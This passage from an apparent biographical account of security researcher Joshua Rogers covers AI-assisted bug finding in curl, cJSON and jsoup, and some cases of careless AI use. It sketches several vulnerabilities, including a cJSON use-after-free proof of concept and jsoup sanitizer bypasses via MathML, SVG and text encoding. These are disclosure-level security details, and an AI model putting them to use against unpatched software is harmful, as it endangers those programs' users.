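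None of these totals is a count of CVEs. Elektroniktidningen reported that none of the first 50 bugs was critical, and Stenberg describes most of the issues as mixed-up variables, small memory leaks and similar mistakes. One leak had been in the code for over a decade. Rogers's reports stood out because there were so many of them. Google's Big Sleep team had already used AI to find a real vulnerability in curl, which it reported in August and which became CVE-2025-9086.

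Stenberg attributes the number mainly to the scanner's ability to read source code without building the program. Curl can be built for many systems and with many combinations of outside libraries, and older analysers examine only the code included in a particular build. ZeroPath's scanner therefore covered code that hardly any other tool had examined.

### Two of the findings

One bug affected email encryption. When curl connects to a mail server using SMTP, the standard protocol for sending mail, the server replies with a list of the features it supports. If the list includes the word STARTTLS, the two can switch to an encrypted connection. The SMTP standard requires programs to accept such words in any mix of capitals and lower case, but curl recognised only capitals, so it could send mail unencrypted if a server offered "starttls". The code looks correct to anyone who doesn't know that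 rule. The scanner found the same mistake in curl's handling of IMAP, a protocol for reading mail.

The other was the report that started the exchange. The scanner found a memory error in curl's code for logging in to FTP servers with Kerberos, a system for proving identity across a network. Rogers first described it as an out-of-bounds read and later as a buffer overflow. Normally it would have been a vulnerability, but a second bug sent the same code into an endless loop during ordinary use, so an attacker could not reach the memory error. The feature had not worked since 2024, and nobody had complained. Stenberg writes that only "sheer luck" kept the error from getting a CVE. The developers removed the feature.

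ZeroPath credits its scanner with finding that the whole feature was broken. Rogers's blog post also lists the endless loop among the scanner's discoveries, but on the podcast he said "we realized" it while working through the report with curl. It may have taken both the scanner and that work with curl.

### Stenberg's verdict and Rogers's forecast

Stenberg told Elektroniktidningen that "a good tool in the hands of a competent person is a powerful ..." He called the scanners an evolution more than a revolution, noting that curl normally fixes several hundred bugs per release, but said he might be speaking too early.

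Rogers chose the scanner, wrote the rule and earned Stenberg's trust with careful early reports, but by ZeroPath's count most of the fixes came from raw results that the curl developers sorted themselves. Stenberg, who works on curl as a job, welcomed the lists, but Bressers worried about how such lists would affect someone who maintains a project for an hour a week. Rogers had no real answer, and recalled that Squid's developers had needed years to get through a much shorter list. Rogers suggested that vendors give open-source projects free access to their scanners so that maintainers could run the scans themselves.

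Rogers expected the scanners to matter as much as the fuzzing tools that became popular around 2013, and to take work away from penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems and report how they did it. In a post, Rogers wrote that AI would "not completely" replace these testers, but thought it would replace much of their work, starting with source code review, and probably many of the people. Rogers considered the scanners already a replacement for human reviewers of less critical programs. For code that protected large sums of money, like that of Rogers's employer, the scanners were still an aid to human reviewers, though Rogers expected that to change. Rogers thought the testers who kept their jobs would be those who could find weaknesses in a whole system, because the hardest part of hacking is knowing what to hack.

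## Finding vulnerabilities with AI, late 2025 to 2026

Rogers disliked AI-written code before testing the scanners, and still disliked it after the success with curl. The essay *LLMs are destroying art*, from March 2025, describes a one-line change Rogers submitted to an AI-generated project. The change used JavaScript operators in a Python program and broke features Rogers did not need. Rogers did not care, because nobody had cared enough to write the project themselves. Rogers argued that people enjoy good code, much as they enjoy a painting, for the thought someone put into it, and that generated code offers only its output.

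### Careless use of AI

After that complaint about craft, Rogers wrote four posts between November 2025 and January 2026 criticizing people who trusted AI without checking it.

One case involved nginx, a web server that can also forward requests to another site, which an administrator specifies by name. By default, nginx looks up the numeric address for that name once, when it starts, and uses it until someone restarts the program. If the other site moves to a new address, nginx keeps sending requests to the old one, even if someone else now has it.

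In *Another AI slop story*, Rogers describes a company that used nginx to forward data about its visitors to Amplitude, an analytics service, because ad blockers stop browsers from contacting Amplitude directly. Amplitude's addresses changed, and other websites took over the old ones. The company's server then sent its visitors' data, including login cookies, to those websites. Rogers diagnosed the fault, looked for the same mistake elsewhere, and found five unsafe proxies, four of them running nginx.

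The company's incident team closed the report on the last one as "not real". The employee responsible for the server told Rogers that the nginx documentation attached to the report was outdated and that a test had shown no problem. Rogers set up a small nginx proxy and recorded a video of the fault, using tcpdump, a program that displays network traffic, to show that nginx did not look up addresses again after starting. The employee then admitted asking ChatGPT, which had answered that Rogers was wrong. The team reopened the incident.

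Rogers thought that developers once had to stop and investigate, and that AI now lets them assume they understand more than they do. This is a single incident that only Rogers has described, but the team had already handled three nginx proxies with the same fault, so it had good reason to doubt ChatGPT's answer.

Rogers also wrote an automatic check for the fault and offered it to gixy-ng, a version of Gixy, a static analysis tool for nginx settings. Rogers writes in *From gixy-ng to Gixy-Next* that the maintainer used AI to write a reply that dismissed the check because nginx documents the behaviour and people who restart nginx regularly aren't affected.

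By then Rogers and the maintainer were already at odds. Rogers had contributed changes to about 4,000 lines, some of them after discovering that Gixy crashed on very large configurations and still reported success. The maintainer later had coding assistants rewrite some of his patches. One of these patches fixed a fault in how Gixy loaded a configuration from a single file, which affected every check. According to Rogers's *Gixy-Next*, the assistant's version fixed only one check and came with a faulty test that passed. The maintainer replied, "as long as tests pass, I am happy". Rogers then started a separate version, Gixy-Next. Its rules allow AI-written code if contributors disclose it, understand it and keep it reviewable.

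In October 2025 Rogers reported two flaws in nextjs-auth0, code for adding logins to websites from Okta, which sells login software. In one, the code put the address of the page a user would return to into a link without encoding it, so an attacker could use that address to add extra parameters to the login request. Rogers submitted a one-line fix. He writes in *AI slop security engineering* that three weeks later an Okta employee closed his submission and submitted the same change under a stranger's name. The employee confirmed that an AI workflow had confused the details, but did not correct the authorship in the project's history.

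Okta did thank Rogers for the discovery in *Improper Validation of Query Parameters in Auth0 Next.js SDK CVE-2025-67716* (2025). A second advisory from the same day, *Improper Request Caching Lookup in the Auth0 Next.js SDK CVE-2025-67490* (2025), credits Rogers with finding a flaw that could mix up cached results when several requests arrived at once. This flaw is probably the other bug, which Okta's staff had refused to treat as a security issue unless Rogers made a video of an attack.

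### AISLE and the June 2026 curl release

By March 2026 Rogers was writing for AISLE, a company whose AI software finds and fixes vulnerabilities. On 3 March AISLE published a post under Rogers's name about flaws in Amazon's cryptographic code. It is unclear exactly when Rogers joined or in what role.

On 24 June 2026 the curl project released version 8.21.0, which fixed 18 CVEs, more than any earlier release. AISLE (2026) claimed credit for six of them. Rogers reported curl flaws for AISLE that year, but the company credited only its research team in the announcement, so it is unclear how many of the six he found.

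Three of the six were memory errors, and the other three were mistakes about identity. For example, curl could pick another user's password from a file of saved logins.

The oldest, CVE-2026-8932, had been in curl since 22 March 2001. It involves mutual TLS, a form of encrypted connection in which both the client and the server prove their identities with a certificate and a private key. Setting up such a connection takes time, so libcurl, the library that other programs use to run curl's code, keeps connections open after use and reuses them. Before reusing one, it should check that the new request has the same settings, but the check could miss a change of certificate or key.

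If a program contacts a server with Alice's certificate and then again with Bob's, libcurl could send Bob's request over Alice's connection. The server checked the certificate when the connection opened, so it would treat the request as Alice's. Bob might then see Alice's data or act in Alice's name.

AISLE presented the release as a victory over its competitors. By its count, the next AI-based organisation had three CVEs, and researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had one each. AISLE took this as support for its view that a well-built system around cheaper models can outperform the most powerful ones. The counts are weak evidence because they leave out how long each group looked, how much it spent and how many false reports it sent.

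Stenberg's posts from August support AISLE better. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) quotes him as writing on 24 August that Anthropic's Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. The next day he posted the score as "Mythos: 0 Aisle: 29".

Six of AISLE's 29 reports became CVEs, all of low severity. Mythos had found a curl vulnerability in May and had none to add, whereas AISLE found more even after reporting curl flaws in two earlier rounds. Curl credits all six of these later CVEs to Stanislav Fort of AISLE, not to Rogers.

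The AI reports sent to curl have changed a great deal since 2025, when Stenberg was banning people for reporting made-up vulnerabilities. On his blog, daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg writes that he no longer calls such reports slop, because they are typically accurate, though much too wordy. When some opponents of AI urge him to ignore them, he replies that this would leave users exposed to real vulnerabilities. The project has closed its bug bounty, but the reports keep coming. In the last week of August, the number of CVEs awaiting the next release rose from three to ten.

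On 10 November 2026 AISLE announced that Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, had acquired it and that it would now operate as Cohere Cyber. It is unclear whether Rogers still works there.

### cJSON

Rogers continued to publish findings on joshua.hu. *33 Vulnerabilities in cJSON*, from July 2026, lists flaws found with a mix of AI, fuzzing and manual review. Thirteen are memory errors or ways to crash a program. The other 20 are logic errors, most of which lose data or change the wrong part of a document.

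Rogers had given Squid's developers two and a half years before publishing, but did not send cJSON's maintainers a new report. cJSON's development had been largely stagnant for four years. Other people had already reported several of the flaws, and a few of those discussions included a fix that had not been used. Rogers warned that some of the unused fixes added new bugs, and advised anyone using cJSON on data that might come from attackers to consider replacing it.

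One of the memory errors is in a function called overwrite_item, which cJSON uses when it applies a JSON Patch, a list of edits to a document. An edit with an empty path replaces the whole document. The trouble starts when the document is a reference, meaning that it borrows its contents from another document. CJSON marks borrowed contents so that its usual delete function leaves them alone, but overwrite_item ignores the mark. Rogers's proof of concept works like this:

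1. The program reads a document containing an item called "k".
2. It creates a reference that borrows the contents of "k".
3. It applies a patch that replaces the whole of the reference. Overwrite_item frees the borrowed contents, although the original document still needs them.
4. The program deletes the original document. CJSON follows the old link to "k" and uses memory it has already given back.

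An attacker who supplies the patch only needs to leave the path empty, but the application must also pass a reference to the patching function, which many programs may never do.

Another flaw depends on a more ordinary mistake in an application that receives a document and its patch in one request. If the application applies the patch to the whole request instead of only the document, an attacker can send an edit that deletes the patch itself. After that edit, cJSON tries to read the next one from memory it has just freed.

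Coopersmith (2026), in *33 Vulnerabilities in cJSON*, passed the findings to the oss-security mailing list. Funk (2026) replied there that Rogers was complaining about presumably unpaid maintainers while being too lazy to write the whole post. Rogers had admitted using AI to help write it because describing 33 flaws by hand was "miserable". The criticism about maintainers seems harsh, since the post is mainly a warning to users. The charge of laziness is stronger, because Rogers's 2025 essay had called people who need language models to write "artistically empty".

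In late November, Debian's *Information on source package cjson* still listed six unfixed CVEs in the library. At least one of them appears unrelated to Rogers's list.

### Sanitizers as a check on AI findings

A language model can give a convincing explanation of a memory error that doesn't exist. The site joshua.hu lists a post by Rogers called *Lessons from using sanitizers as an oracle for LLM vulnerability triage*. In software testing, an oracle is a way to decide whether a result is correct.

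The cJSON proofs of concept show how sanitizers can confirm suspected memory errors. For each one, the researcher writes a proof of concept, compiles it and the library with sanitizers, and runs it. For overwrite_item, the sanitizer's output gives the line that read freed memory, the calls that freed it and the calls that allocated it. If these match the explanation, the error is real. A clean run gives no evidence of the error, but the test may have missed it.

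The method has limits. A sanitizer won't report a logic error that edits the wrong part of a document, because the error breaks no memory rule. The mistake can also be in the test program, though in one case Rogers pointed out that the error occurred inside cJSON before the test program could have misused anything. Attackers may be unable to trigger even a confirmed error in real applications.

Sanitizers can also contribute to a crash, because their checks make each function call use more of the stack. The cJSON library makes another function call for each level of nested data it copies, and stops at 10,000 levels. On Rogers's machine, the stack had room for 87,155 calls without sanitizers but only 5,333 with both enabled. Copying a structure that contains itself therefore crashed the test build, while an ordinary build reached the limit and stopped safely.

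Rogers counted this as one of the 33 because cJSON's own tests crash when developers turn on the project's sanitizer option. On an ordinary computer it is more of a testing problem than a vulnerability. It could matter on small devices, since by Rogers's figures 10,000 calls would need nearly a megabyte even without sanitizers.

### The jsoup reports

The maintainer of jsoup did answer the four reports that Rogers (2026) published in August, and gave reasons for rejecting each as a vulnerability.

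Jsoup cleans a web page by keeping only the tags on an approved list. Two of the attacks worked because jsoup and the browser read the same text differently. One used MathML, a markup language for formulas. Jsoup treated the contents of a style tag inside the formula as plain text and left them unchanged, but a browser read them as an image tag with a script attached and ran the script. The other did the same with SVG, a format for drawings. Jsoup normally cleaned SVG correctly, but an extra strikethrough tag made it misread what followed.

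Both attacks required a developer to add tags to the list, so the maintainer cited the rules for assigning CVEs, which advise against counting well-documented, non-default settings as vulnerabilities. The maintainer fixed the strikethrough problem as an ordinary parsing bug and did not change the MathML behaviour.

A third attack used an older encoding for Japanese text, in which some characters consist of the same bytes as the symbols that mark HTML tags. Rogers wrote a line of Japanese characters that jsoup accepted as harmless text. If an application sent the page in that encoding but labelled it as a different one, the browser would read the line as a script. Rogers argued that whoever supplied the page could choose its encoding. The maintainer attributed the problem to the wrong label and made no changes.

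Rogers had a stronger case with the memory problem, which did not depend on unusual settings. XML documents can declare namespaces, which show what set of names a tag belongs to. At every nested tag, jsoup copied all the declarations from the tags above. If each tag adds one declaration, the number of copies for n tags is roughly:

1 + 2 + 3 + ... + n = n(n + 1) / 2

Doubling the nesting depth roughly quadruples the copying. In Rogers's test, 8,000 levels of nesting took 2.3 seconds, 16,000 took 7.2 seconds, and 32,000 used up the available memory. The same nesting without declarations took about 3 milliseconds. Jsoup automatically switches to its XML parser when a website labels a page as XML.

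The maintainer fixed this but declined to request a CVE, partly because the attack neither exposed nor altered data. Squid's developers, by contrast, issued CVEs for several flaws that they described only as ways to crash the proxy.

### Views on AI and security in 2026

In May 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP offered to sell internal code from GitHub, the site where many developers store their projects, for $50,000. In *GitHub Got Hacked. The AI Security Arms Race is Here*, Rogers (2026) expected criminals to search that code for vulnerabilities with AI. Rogers wrote that attackers were already turning published flaws into working attacks within hours, so defenders had to fix flaws faster as well as find them. Rogers thought the abilities that help AI find flaws also make it good at triaging them, fixing them and checking the fixes.

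The essay appeared on AISLE's blog and ends by promoting the company's product, with a claimed false positive rate below 5% and an average of four days to a fix. The break-in is also weak evidence of an AI arms race, since Evron (2026), in *The GitHub Breach and VS Code Extensions*, traces it to a developer who installed a malicious code editor add-on. Rogers's argument, which is more plausible, concerned what attackers could do with the stolen code afterwards.

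Two essays from August are more personal. In one, Rogers tried a dozen redesigns of a security company's web page of CVEs. They thought somebody had made the page with AI and nobody had had the taste to reject it. They wrote that good design depends on knowing which choices matter for a particular purpose, and that language models lack this knowledge and using more tokens doesn't supply it.

In the other essay, Rogers uses short invented conversations to explore who deserves credit for a discovery made with AI. In one, a speaker who has found a new exploit admits that AI was a great help. When someone asks whether that means the speaker didn't discover it, the speaker replies, "I ran a marathon wearing shoes, too." In another, somebody hears that a photographer used autofocus and concludes that the camera took the picture. Rogers doesn't state a conclusion, but the comparisons suggest that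 a researcher can use AI and still deserve the credit.
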